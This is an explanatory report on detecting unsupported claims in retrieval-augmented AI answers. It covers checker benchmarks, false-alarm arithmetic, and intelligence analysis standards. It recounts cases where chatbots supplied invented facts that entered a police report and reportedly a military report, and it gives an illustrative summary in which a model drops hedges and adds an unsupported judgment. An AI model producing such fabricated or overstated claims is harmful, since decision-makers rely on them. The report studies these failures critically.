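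Finding the exact unsupported words was harder. On the larger set, only 40% of the text RT4CHART highlighted was unsupported, partly because it tends to mark whole sentences. It also identified just 41% of the answers that contradicted their documents.

Splitting the answer matters because an average score can hide one bad sentence. When Bouke scored RAGTruth answers by their weakest sentence instead of the mean of all sentences, the chance of ranking a faulty answer below a sound one rose from 74% to 81%. The split must also keep words such as "not", "some" and "may". If it turns "the drug may help some patients" into "the drug helps patients", the checker will test a claim that isn't in the answer.

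### Trained verifiers, language-model judges and sensitivity

A trained verifier is a model, usually small, that has learned from labelled examples to judge whether a document supports a claim. HHEM, MiniCheck and AlignScore are trained verifiers. A language-model judge is a general-purpose model prompted to compare a claim with a document.

Bouke's 2026 method uses neither labels nor a judge. It asks how much less likely a sentence becomes when the documents are taken away:

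gap = average log-probability of the words with the documents − the same without them

Suppose a sentence's average is −1.0 with the documents and −2.5 without them. The gap of 1.5 suggests that the sentence depends on the documents. If the averages are −1.8 and −1.9, the gap is only 0.1, and the method flags the sentence. Any language model that exposes its word probabilities can do the scoring, so the method also works on answers from a closed commercial system.

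Bouke compared all three approaches on the same sentences. The figures are AUCs for single sentences, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Checker | RAGTruth | TofuEval (meetings) | RAGBench (short answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| Sensitivity gap, 14 billion parameters | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |

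The judge was best on all three collections, but the sensitivity method's main advantage is that it needs less computing. The version that needs least, with a scoring model of 1.5 billion parameters, reached 0.717 on RAGTruth with about one forty-seventh of the judge's computing. MiniCheck, a trained verifier, reached 0.831 with only about 1.7 times as much computing as that version. The sensitivity method is therefore most useful where no trained verifier suits the language or subject.

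The method can miss an unsupported sentence on the same topic as the documents, because removing them may also make that sentence less likely. It may also flag a well-supported sentence if the scoring model already rates it as likely without the documents, which is why short factual answers gave the worst results. A fuller version also removes one passage at a time to find which one each sentence depends on most. Three annotators judged that this passage fully supported the sentence in 58% of 120 supported cases and at least partly in 82.5%. Bouke recommends the method for deciding what a person should read first, not for blocking text automatically.

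Checkers that read a model's internal activity, such as Xiong and colleagues' RAGLens, are another option for developers who run their own models.

### Do automated graders agree with people?

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* tested combinations of model and prompt on four human-labeled datasets. The best combination had an average balanced accuracy of 77%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty answers caught and the share of sound answers passed, so random guessing would score 50%. The most difficult dataset, FaithBench, consists of article summaries that detectors had often disagreed about, and the best score on it was 69%.

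FaithJudge, which the same paper introduces, raised this to 84%. It shows the judge nine other summaries of the same article, with the errors people marked in them. It caught 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of 203 sound ones. This works well for a leaderboard that reuses the same articles, but a live system has no marked answers to show the judge.

These figures leave out borderline cases, including 84 summaries with "benign" additions, which are true but absent from the article. Such additions are strictly unsupported claims. FaithJudge passed 50 of these 84 summaries, so if all 84 count as faulty, it caught 356 of 480 faulty summaries, or 74%.

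In the much larger TREC study, GPT-4o and human judges graded 6,742 pairs of sentences and cited passages for full, partial or no support, and they agreed on 56%. The totals for each grade imply about 34% agreement by chance, which gives a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.33, compared with 0.77 for the Stanford legal graders. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 18% of pairs, compared with 35% for the human judges. Even so, it ranked the competing systems in much the same order as they did, so a grader can be good enough to compare systems even if its grades for individual sentences are unreliable.

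When the software and a human judge disagree, the software is sometimes right. Another person re-examined 537 of the disputed pairs without seeing the earlier grades. In the main part of the study, this person sided with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original human judge 31% of the time. In one case, the human judge marked a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated as unsupported, although the passage stated this. GPT-4o graded it correctly. Human judges sometimes missed text in the middle or at the end of a passage, or seemed to rely on what they already knew. GPT-4o overlooked the ends of sentences, confused police with security specialists, and gave partial credit to passages that only shared a theme with the claim.

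When human judges could see GPT-4o's grade first, agreement rose to 72%. Some of the increase may have come from judges correcting careless reading, and some from judges deferring to the model. Llama 3.1 also agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the human judges, so a second model's agreement, as in Jia and colleagues' study, is weaker evidence than a second person's would be.

Smaller studies found closer agreement. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), two experts scored 50 answers, and their scores correlated at 0.96. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with each expert's at above 0.77 and were slightly higher than either's. The questions came from standard benchmarks, and a high correlation is easier to achieve than an exact match of grades. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), one person labelled 492 sentences from summaries. Qwen3-32B disagreed with the labels on 10% to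 14% of sentences, depending on the collection. Llama-3.1-8B, the weakest judge, disagreed on up to 29%.

### Why most flags can be wrong

When unsupported claims are rare, most of the claims a checker flags can be false alarms, even if it wrongly flags only 10% of good claims. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and that a checker catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It catches 24 unsupported claims, misses 6, and wrongly flags 97 of the 970 good ones. Only 24 of its 121 flags, or about one in five, are correct.

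In general, if a share u of claims is unsupported, and the checker catches a share s of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of flags that are right = u × s / ( u × s + (1 − u) × f )

| Unsupported, out of 1,000 | Good claims wrongly flagged | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 24 | 6 | 97 | 20% |
| 30 | 1% | 24 | 6 | 10 | 71% |
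| 330 | 10% | 264 | 66 | 67 | 80% |

The last row uses roughly the error rate that Oumi found in Google's AI Overviews. The checker is the same as in the first row, but most of its flags are correct. Published precision figures come from test collections in which faulty answers are common, so they will overstate a checker's precision on a system that makes few errors. As a system improves, a larger share of its checker's warnings are false, and users may learn to ignore them.

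A checker like the one in the first row is still useful. A person who read only the 121 flagged claims instead of all 1,000 would find four-fifths of the unsupported ones, and 0.7% of the unflagged claims would be unsupported, compared with 3% of all claims. Deleting every flagged claim would be a poor policy because it would remove four good claims for every bad one. Flagging whole answers is no better, because an answer with 20 good claims has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm if false alarms are independent.

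A second checker could review the claims the first one flagged. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about two-thirds of the claims both flagged would be real errors, but the pair would miss 11 of the 30 errors instead of 6. Two language models are unlikely to make fully independent mistakes.

### What people still have to check

Comparing a claim with its source cannot show whether the source is true. The invented hot-dog championship would pass every checker described here because the answer matches the blog post. A person has to decide whether the source is competent, current and honest.

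These checkers also start from the claims in the answer, so they don't detect what it leaves out. "Harrow Bridge is closed to vehicles" passes, even though the answer omits the next sentence of the report, which a reader on foot needed. The TREC track measures omissions separately, by listing key facts from the relevant documents and checking each answer for them. Someone must first establish which documents are relevant. For an ordinary answer, a person has to read at least the main documents and look for what is missing.

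Conclusions that draw on several documents are harder to check. RT4CHART can combine sentences when the claim follows strictly from them, as with the trial extension. But suppose an answer concludes from the engineer's estimate and the police report that Harrow Bridge will probably stay closed for more than a month. No report states this, so a strict checker will label it baseless, while a lenient one may accept it because the reports cover the same subject. Neither result shows whether the evidence makes the conclusion likely. The TREC judges saw only one cited passage at a time, so they could give a sentence that needed two passages partial support at best.

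Some errors also deserve a close reading because checkers and annotators often miss them. Yu and colleagues sorted 3,540 unsupported passages that the original RAGTruth annotators had overlooked:

| Kind of error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim wider than the source | 39% | The "easiest" place to enter a country becomes a "common route" |
| Numbers or logic | 25% | 100 people, five of them crew, become 100 passengers and five crew |
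| Inference stated as fact | 18% | A discussion of whether a fraternity could sue becomes a firm statement about its case |
| Interference from training | 8% | "Joe Doe" becomes "John Doe" |
| Other | 10% | |

RT4CHART can miss a change from a hedged statement to a firm one, and Yu and colleagues do not regard it as a substitute for full human review when the stakes are high. A reviewer should therefore compare numbers, names, and words such as "some" and "may" with the source even where the software flags nothing. Doing this before looking at the software's result would also help, given how much more often judges in the TREC study agreed with GPT-4o when they saw its grade first.

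Spot checks are a weak safeguard against unsupported claims that were not flagged. In the example of 1,000 claims, 879 have no flag, and six of those are unsupported. A random sample of 100 unflagged claims would miss all six almost half the time. A reviewer with limited time would do better to check every claim that a decision depends on.

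## Have unsupported claims reached real intelligence reports?

Unsupported claims have reached real intelligence reports at least once and probably twice. In January 2026 the head of West Midlands Police in England publicly admitted that a football match mentioned in one of the force's intelligence reports had never taken place, and that the error came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. In September CNN reported that a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo had nearly led US forces to board the ship. The second case was potentially far more serious, but it rests on anonymous sources.

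### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises how CNN believes this came about:

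1. An analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific queried a chatbot, using intelligence related to the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo.
2. The system combined open-source material with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other signals. It concluded that the cargo was nuclear weapons components.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
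4. US forces prepared to intercept the ship.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

CNN spoke to four people familiar with the episode, but not all of them confirmed every detail. An extract in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) gives the number of sources for the main points.

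| Point | Basis |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four anonymous sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two of the four, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | Unknown; CNN could not find out |
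| Which chatbot the analyst used, and how it found or received its documents | Not public |

At least three people therefore described military preparations, which makes it unlikely that one person invented the story. They could still have learned some of it from one another or from the same internal account. The claim about nearly starting a war is one person's judgement. Boarding a Chinese ship by force would have been dangerous, but nobody can know how China would have responded.

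Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command responded to CNN. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, did not immediately reply to questions either. The military has apparently neither confirmed nor denied the account since.

### Where the error could have come from

The reported mix of open-source and classified material suggests that the model had documents in its context. This is a case of retrieval-augmented generation only if a search step fetched those documents, but the analyst may have pasted them in instead.

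Nobody outside the military and intelligence agencies can tell whether the fault lay in the search, the reading of the manifest or the combining of sources. Each would have left different evidence. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the manifest listed 40 vacuum pumps for a food-packing company:

| Where the error arose | What the system would have done | What someone checking the documents would find |
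|---|---|---|
| Search | Fetched a record about another ship with a similar name, which was carrying nuclear equipment | Support for the claim, but in a document about the wrong ship |
| Reading | Had the right manifest, but described the pumps as equipment for enriching uranium | A manifest that gives a different use |
| Combining | Joined an article on the use of vacuum pumps in enrichment with an intercepted message about an unnamed delivery | Support for each part, but none for the conclusion |
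| Training | Added a nuclear purpose that no document mentions | No support at all |
| Rewriting | Turned "could have a nuclear use" in the first answer into "nuclear weapons components" in the report | A first answer more cautious than the final report |

The analyst reportedly used AI twice, first to identify the cargo and then to produce the report. Peters and Chin-Yee found that models often drop the limits on a finding when they summarise scientific papers, and a model asked to produce a firm, standard report could do the same. But CNN's sources blamed the chatbot's identification of the cargo, which suggests the error came from the first use.

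When officials took a second look at the intelligence, they concluded that the chatbot was wrong. The underlying material therefore probably either contradicted the claim or did not support it, since an intercepted message plainly stating that the ship was carrying nuclear components would have seemed to confirm the report. However, officials may also have had other information about the ship.

The remedy depends on the cause. A better search tool would not help with a misread manifest. Checking the report against the manifest might catch the misreading, but a checker could still pass a claim taken from a record about the wrong ship if it also had that record. If a conclusion drew on several sources, a person would need to judge whether those sources belonged together.

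Four records would probably settle the question: the analyst's query, the documents the model received, its first answer and the final report. It is unclear whether the military kept all four. Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, reports that the US National Archives tells agencies to keep records of their AI use and its results when they rely on them to make decisions. But agencies decide for themselves which uses are important enough to count as federal records.

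The standard format probably made the error harder to notice. Schuler writes that it apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Readers may assume that a report in that format has been through the usual checks. Similarly, the false citations in *Lacey v. State Farm* passed from an outline that nobody checked into a finished legal brief.

### Questions from Congress

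Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for an investigation within days of CNN's story. Targeted News Service carried Reed's announcement on 21 September. According to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), they asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton to give inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to examine the incident. They also wanted to know about any other significant, undisclosed failures of AI-enabled targeting.

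Warner is the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and may have access to classified information about the episode. But the letter cites "a public report" and refers only to a "potential AI-hallucination", so it does not independently confirm CNN's account. IANS notes that the material the senators released did not establish the facts.

In late October, Representatives Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia mentioned the ship in a letter to President Trump. The letter was mainly about his own reported use of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and about preserving White House records. Wilkinson reports that they asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. A briefing on those subjects might not cover the analyst's chatbot. No inspector general appears to have published findings on the ship by early December.

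Some later accounts also changed details of CNN's story. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering that AI had generated the report, but according to CNN, the analyst wrote the report and other officials discovered the problem. Wilkinson refers to a misidentified ship, whereas CNN described misidentified cargo. A newsletter that Sommer (2026) reposted on social media turned the planned boarding into a "military strike". Nothing indicates that AI caused any of these changes. People make the same kinds of error when they retell a source, so a mistake in an AI-assisted report did not necessarily come from the AI.

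### The football match that never happened

The police case began with a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. A local safety group barred Maccabi's supporters from attending, on the advice of West Midlands Police. The force's intelligence report on the risk of disorder referred to an earlier match in England between Maccabi and West Ham United that never took place.

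The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told Parliament's Home Affairs Committee that the force did not use AI and that the error had come from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter to the committee dated 12 January 2026, saying he had since learned that the match came from Copilot. Unlike CNN's account of the ship, this is a written admission by a named official.

Guildford did not say in the letter whether Copilot had searched the web, so the cause of this error is also uncertain. The model would have produced the match from its training if Copilot had not searched, but if it had, it might have found pages about each club's European matches and wrongly combined them. The links might then have opened real pages about West Ham or Maccabi, and an officer who only glanced at them could have missed the mistake.

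The correction also shows how easily an organisation can lose track of where a claim came from. Senior officers had defended the report in public without knowing that a chatbot had supplied part of it. Once an officer had copied the match into the report, nothing in the wording distinguished it from information a person had checked.

The match Copilot invented was only one of the report's errors. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, examined the force's work and described several others in a letter to the home secretary on 14 January, including exaggerated claims about disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. He attributed the failures largely to confirmation bias, meaning that the force had looked for evidence to support the decision it preferred. The invented match supported that decision, which may be why nobody questioned it. The police might well have recommended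 the same ban without it.

Checking the match would have taken a minute or two, because football results are public. The cargo was probably harder to check, since the evidence included classified intercepts and few people would have had access to all of it. In both cases, the error ended up in a document that other people used to make a decision.

### A different kind of failure in Minab

The senators' letter links the ship to a US strike that hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Wilkinson reports that the strike killed 123 children. According to IANS, the senators cited public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one of the targets as a school.

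Both explanations are possible without a model inventing anything. If an old record listed the site as a military building, a system that repeated this would have matched its source but been wrong. If a current record included the note and the system or its users overlooked it, the failure was an omission. Claim-by-claim checkers miss both kinds of error.

Raskin and Garcia raised the possibility that the strike followed "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot", but the senators described a targeting platform, which may work very differently. The strike is therefore poor evidence about unsupported claims in chatbot answers, though its consequences were much worse than in the other two cases.

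It does raise the same question about human checking. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early AI work, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a neglected career field and recalled struggling to find people for it as early as 2017. Requiring a person to check every AI output will achieve little if too few people have the skills or time to do it.

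### Why two cases cannot give an error rate

These cases establish that a chatbot's false claim can get into an official report, and they show how: someone copies or reformats the answer, and later readers treat it as ordinary staff work. They do not show how often this happens. The number of cases that become public depends on three quantities:

known cases = N × p × d

where N is the number of reports written with AI, p is the share containing a serious unsupported claim, and d is the chance that such a claim is discovered and becomes public. Only the number of known cases is available. With two of them, very different error rates are possible:

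| AI-assisted reports (N) | Chance that an error becomes public (d) | Share of reports with a serious error (p) |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 20% |

Except for the two known cases, the figures in this table are invented, and no public evidence shows which row is closest to the truth. The chance of discovering a mistake in a routine report is probably low. The police report received unusual scrutiny because the ban on supporters became a national controversy, and officials re-examined the ship report because they were about to act on it. A similar mistake about a cargo that nobody planned to seize could easily have gone unnoticed.

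According to the newsletter that Sommer reposted, a source told CNN that such hallucinations were not isolated across the intelligence community. The remark is anonymous and secondhand, and it includes no figure. The senators also mentioned public reports of repeated "spurious outputs" from targeting platforms, but these included errors caused by outdated data as well as hallucinations.

The US military may not have a figure either. Schuler reports that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures and have no single standard for verifying AI output. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programmes for Congress. The audit found that the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of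 AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

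## Why is retrieval not enough to ground an intelligence summary?

US intelligence agencies have had common rules for their own reports since 2007, though they may have no single standard for verifying AI output. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets out the current rules in two directives. Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), governs reasoning and wording, and Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, governs citations. A RAG system can attach a real, relevant report to every sentence of a summary and still break many of these rules, because they also cover what an analyst concludes from the reports.

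### What the directives require

Under Directive 203, a reader must be able to tell three things apart:

- **Information:** what the sources reported.
- **Assumptions:** suppositions that frame or support the argument.
- **Judgments:** conclusions drawn from the information and the assumptions.

If an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state it and explain what follows if it is wrong. Analysts should also acknowledge significant evidence against a judgment, assess plausible alternatives and address gaps in the information.

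Words for likelihood have fixed meanings:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on how good the basis for a judgment is. An analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads, but low confidence that a coup has an even chance of succeeding. To avoid confusion, analysts are not allowed to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

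Directive 203 also tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. This limits when a system can abstain, which is often the best response for an ordinary RAG system when the documents don't settle a question. Intelligence reports rarely settle the question, and the reader still needs to know what is likely.

Directive 206 requires a numbered endnote wherever part of the analysis depends on a source. Analysts should cite the most original source available and describe anything that affects its credibility, such as its access, motives and possible deception. ODNI also strongly encourages a short statement of which sources matter most and which corroborate or conflict with one another.

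The directive applies only to designated types of report. An urgent report can go out without full sourcing, as long as a sourced version follows within 30 days. US forces could have boarded the Chinese ship long before such a deadline, though it is unclear whether the directive covered that report.

### Tools in use and planned

The CIA's Osiris platform already uses language models to condense large volumes of open-source material and includes a chatbot for analysts' questions, according to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief.

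The CIA plans to go further and put AI "coworkers" inside its analytic platforms, its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech on 9 April 2026. He said they would not do analysts' thinking but would "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards" (Government Executive, 2026). Of these tasks, drafting key judgments carries the most risk of unsupported claims, because the judgments do not appear in any source.

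Ellis also said that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). People also drop hedges when they report claims like this. The headline of Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes a stronger claim, but the article says only that the report "may be" the first with no human involvement.

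CIA Director John Ratcliffe has since argued for speed. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes him as saying that no approach to new technology is risk-free and that the agency cannot wait for one.

### Three reports and a fluent summary

Suppose an analyst asks a RAG system what a foreign government is doing at the port of Dorva. The port and the reports are invented. The system retrieves:

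- **Report 1** (human source, 3 March): "A port official said that trucks at Dorva on 2 March were possibly carrying air-defence missiles for the northern brigade. He did not see the cargo."
- **Report 2** (satellite imagery, 3 March): "At 11:00 on 2 March, 12 trucks at Dorva were unloading bridge sections. Three more trucks remained covered. No missile equipment was visible."
- **Report 3** (partner country's service, 5 March): "According to a port official, missiles for the northern brigade came through Dorva on 2 March." A source note at the end identifies him as the official in Report 1.

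The system writes this summary:

| Sentence | Cites | What the reports support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trucks unloaded cargo at Dorva on 2 March. | Report 2 | All of it |
| 2. They delivered air-defence missiles for the northern brigade. | Reports 1 and 3 | An official who had not seen the cargo said this was possible |
| 3. Two separate sources reported the delivery. | Reports 1 and 3 | One source, reported twice |
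| 4. The government is preparing to close its northern airspace. | Reports 1 and 3 | Nothing, because no report mentions airspace |

Every citation leads to a real report about the right port on the right day, but the main judgment, in sentence 4, has no support. The summary also cites the imagery for the trucks' arrival but omits what they were unloading, which is the best evidence against sentence 2.

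### Conclusions that no report states

Sentence 4 could be right even though no report states it, because a judgment, as Directive 203 defines it, goes beyond the reported information. Rashkin and colleagues test for support by whether a reader would affirm "According to this source, s". That test suits reported information well, but many sound judgments would fail it. Retrieval can supply the evidence for a judgment, but someone still has to make the inference and check it.

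Part of that check is arithmetic. Suppose it is likely that the trucks carried missiles and, if they did, likely that the government means to close the airspace. "Likely" covers 55% to 80%, so the chance that both are true is between

0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 30% and 0.80 × 0.80 = 64%

In the directive's terms, that is from "unlikely" to "likely". Adding a third likely step lowers the range to 17% to 51%. A summary that describes each step and the conclusion as likely may overstate the conclusion's probability, even if every step has a good citation.

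Researchers at the US National Security Agency (NSA) and four partner institutions found that combining documents was also a problem in practice. Their article in *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the NSA's research journal The Next Wave, describes a prototype that lets analysts question a large set of documents. It worked well when one document held the answer, such as the departure time of a flight to Denver. It had trouble when the answer depended on many documents, such as a list of every product mentioned in a collection.

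Processing the documents in batches did not fully solve this, because if one batch links person A to person B and another links B to person C, the model may never connect A to C. Models now accept much longer inputs, which should help when the relevant reports fit in one context. But a model can still synthesize them poorly, as the errors of Hirsch and colleagues' research agents showed.

### Lost attributions and lost doubt

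Sentence 2 of the Dorva summary changes "an official said that trucks were possibly carrying missiles" into a claim that missiles were delivered. It omits both the speaker and his uncertainty. A reader who knows that the claim came from an official who never saw the cargo will give it much less weight.

An AI tool's choice of words can also blur the line between reporting and judgment. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024), a US government intelligence analyst, gives the example of a surveillance report in which a suspected spy drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over at the roadside. Summarizing this as driving "evasively" replaces three observations with an interpretation. McMahon argues that the tool should present the observations first, then add that they may indicate an attempt to shake off surveillance, and cite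 a source for what such attempts look like.

Evidence from other fields suggests that models often make such changes. The models Peters and Chin-Yee tested broadened cautious medical conclusions, many of the errors Yu and colleagues collected were inferences stated as fact, and Westlaw's tool attributed a company's words to a court. None of these studies used intelligence reports, so we don't know how often models drop a source's "possibly" from one. Asking a model to keep every hedge may not be enough, since asking for accuracy mostly backfired when Peters and Chin-Yee tried it.

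Intelligence also passes through many people before a system retrieves it. Report 3 was already missing the word "possibly" when the system retrieved it, so a summary of Report 3 alone could be completely faithful to it and still repeat the overstatement. If a hedge independently had a 90% chance of surviving each retelling, it would have about a 59% chance of surviving five.

### Repeated, conflicting and planted reports

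A report that repeats another adds no new evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, shows how much harm it does to count one source twice:

odds after = odds before × strength of each independent report

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. A report's strength is how many times more likely the report would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose missiles had a 20% chance of arriving at Dorva that day, which is odds of 1 to 4, and the official's hearsay has a strength of 3. The imagery is evidence against the claim, but it only halves the odds because it shows one moment and three trucks stayed covered.

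| Evidence counted | Odds | Probability of missiles | Directive's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official, once | 3 to 4 | 43% | Unlikely |
| The official, twice | 9 to 4 | 69% | Likely |
| The official once, and the imagery | 3 to 8 | 27% | Unlikely |
| The official twice, and the imagery | 9 to 8 | 53% | Roughly even chance |

Mistaking the repeat for a second source and ignoring the imagery moves the judgment from 27% to 69%.

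Retrieval can make both mistakes more likely. A retriever selects text similar to the question, so a question about missiles could easily return both versions of the official's story but leave out a report about bridge sections because it ranks too low. If the operator's software separates Report 3 from its source note, the model cannot detect that the two reports share a source.

Under Directive 206, analysts should cite the most original source when several sources repeat the same information. AI search tools do not reliably find that source, and in the Tow Center's test some tools cited republished copies of news articles.

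The *ConflictRAG* results suggest even a system that retrieves both sides of a disagreement may fail to report it or resolve it correctly.

Rival governments also deliberately feed false information to the people and sensors that collect intelligence, a problem that is less common in ordinary research. If someone had told the port official to spread the missile story, even a faithful summary of his report would be false. Models would have difficulty noticing this. In *ClashEval*, they often followed an altered document even when they had answered correctly without it, and a model's training data contains nothing about what a particular truck carried last week. Warnings about possible deception usually have to come from the source's description, so a system needs to retrieve that description with the report.

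### Missing reports and readers without access

No report in the example covers the government's plans for its airspace. The question was what the government was doing, so the model added a plausible claim about those plans. Models often did the same in Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft test.

An empty search result is also harder to interpret in intelligence than on a public website. It may mean that nothing happened, that nobody collected the relevant information, that the report is not in the collection being searched, or that the person asking lacks permission to see it. The model receives the same passages in every case, so a sentence such as "there is no sign of preparations" could accurately describe those passages but still be badly misleading about the world.

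The reader of an intelligence summary has even less to go on, because a president or general can rarely check it personally. *AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's own journal by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and their sense-making to an intelligence service, because they cannot be present when a foreign government deliberates.

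Citations help only readers who can look up the sources. Under Directive 206, agencies remove source details before releasing a report to the public, and may alter or remove them in copies for readers with lower clearances. Such a reader might see "trucks delivered missiles" and have no way to learn that the official who was the source never saw the cargo. The summary therefore has to state that uncertainty in the same sentence as the claim.

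### A version that meets the standards

An analyst could write this from the same three reports:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Judgment | The shipment at Dorva on 2 March is unlikely to have included air-defence missiles. |
| Confidence | Confidence in this judgment is low, because it rests on one satellite image and one second-hand account. |
| Evidence against missiles | Imagery from 11:00 shows 12 trucks unloading bridge sections and no missile equipment (Report 2). |
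| Evidence for missiles | A port official said that the trucks were possibly carrying missiles, but he did not see the cargo (Report 1). A partner service's account comes from the same official and does not corroborate him (Report 3). |
| Assumption | The trucks in the image are the ones that the official described. If they are not, the image is much weaker evidence against his account. |
| Alternative | The three covered trucks may have carried missiles. |
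| Gap | No available report covers the government's plans for its northern airspace. |
| What would change the judgment | Launchers or radar vehicles at the northern brigade's base would make a delivery more likely. |

No report states this judgment either, so a strict automated checker would flag the main judgment in both versions. But the second version states its evidence and assumption, so a person can assess the reasoning.

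Writing out the assumption also makes the report easier to correct. McMahon wants an AI tool to revise its findings when new information undermines them, for example when a later surveillance report shows that the suspected spy was not driving the car. If a new image showed that the official had meant a different group of trucks, an analyst would know at once which judgment to reconsider.

A current model might well write something like the second version if given these three reports, their source notes and the directive. The task is small and everything relevant is in the context. With 300 reports, some restricted and many copied from one another, success depends much more on what the search returns and on information that may not be in the reports.

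### What intelligence bodies have studied

The article in The Next Wave is the most detailed public account of an intelligence agency's own work on RAG. It warns that adding documents to the context "does not necessarily reduce hallucinations", although it can narrow the focus of an answer.

Its main experiments compared search methods on 120 questions from the 2024 TREC evaluation. GPT-4o judged pairs of summaries. Because it tended to favour whichever came first, the researchers counted a win only if it chose the same summary in both orders. Summaries based on a search by meaning won on 56 questions and those based on a keyword search won on 22, with 42 ties. Better retrieval therefore seemed to produce better summaries. But the questions covered topics such as funeral costs in Australia, and GPT-4o picked the better summary without counting unsupported claims.

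The researchers also built a display that extracts the assertions in a summary and in its sources and matches them by comparing their vectors. It marks unmatched assertions in the summary in yellow and leaves unused source material uncoloured. For the Dorva summary, this could reveal that the summary omitted the bridge sections, which most claim-by-claim checkers would miss. The method is probably worse at catching lost hedges, because "trucks possibly carrying missiles" and "trucks carrying missiles" are likely to have similar vectors. The article gives no error rate for the display.

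The NSA's Laboratory for Analytic Sciences has also held summer workshops since 2022 on automating a tailored daily report for each analyst. In 2024, more than half of the 43 researchers worked on some form of summarisation. By then, the plan had expanded from a daily report to a range of possible tools, including a search engine, a chatbot and a memory aid.

Measuring compliance with the directives is an open problem. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* lists it as a research question from the intelligence staff of the US Air Force's 55th Wing. The staff consider the ability to summarise everything the agencies know about a subject too useful to ignore, but they point out that a model may invent sources and can produce different outputs from the same input. They add that nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved this way.

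Federal News Network reports that ODNI issued a standard in December 2024 that covers how to cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems. Wider questions remain. According to the Cipher Brief article, Ellis raises several, including how much confidence to place in machine-generated insights and how to distinguish them from human judgment. McMahon argues that ODNI should also update Directive 203 to make clear that the human analyst remains responsible for the analysis.

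### The case for using AI

The strongest argument for these tools is that an analyst who reads and weighs every report by hand may overlook the one that contradicts the main argument. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), a joint report with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, argues that AI could search far more material and show analysts such reports. AI could also translate foreign documents, spot sudden changes in the volume of reporting, suggest other explanations and check drafts for style and tradecraft.

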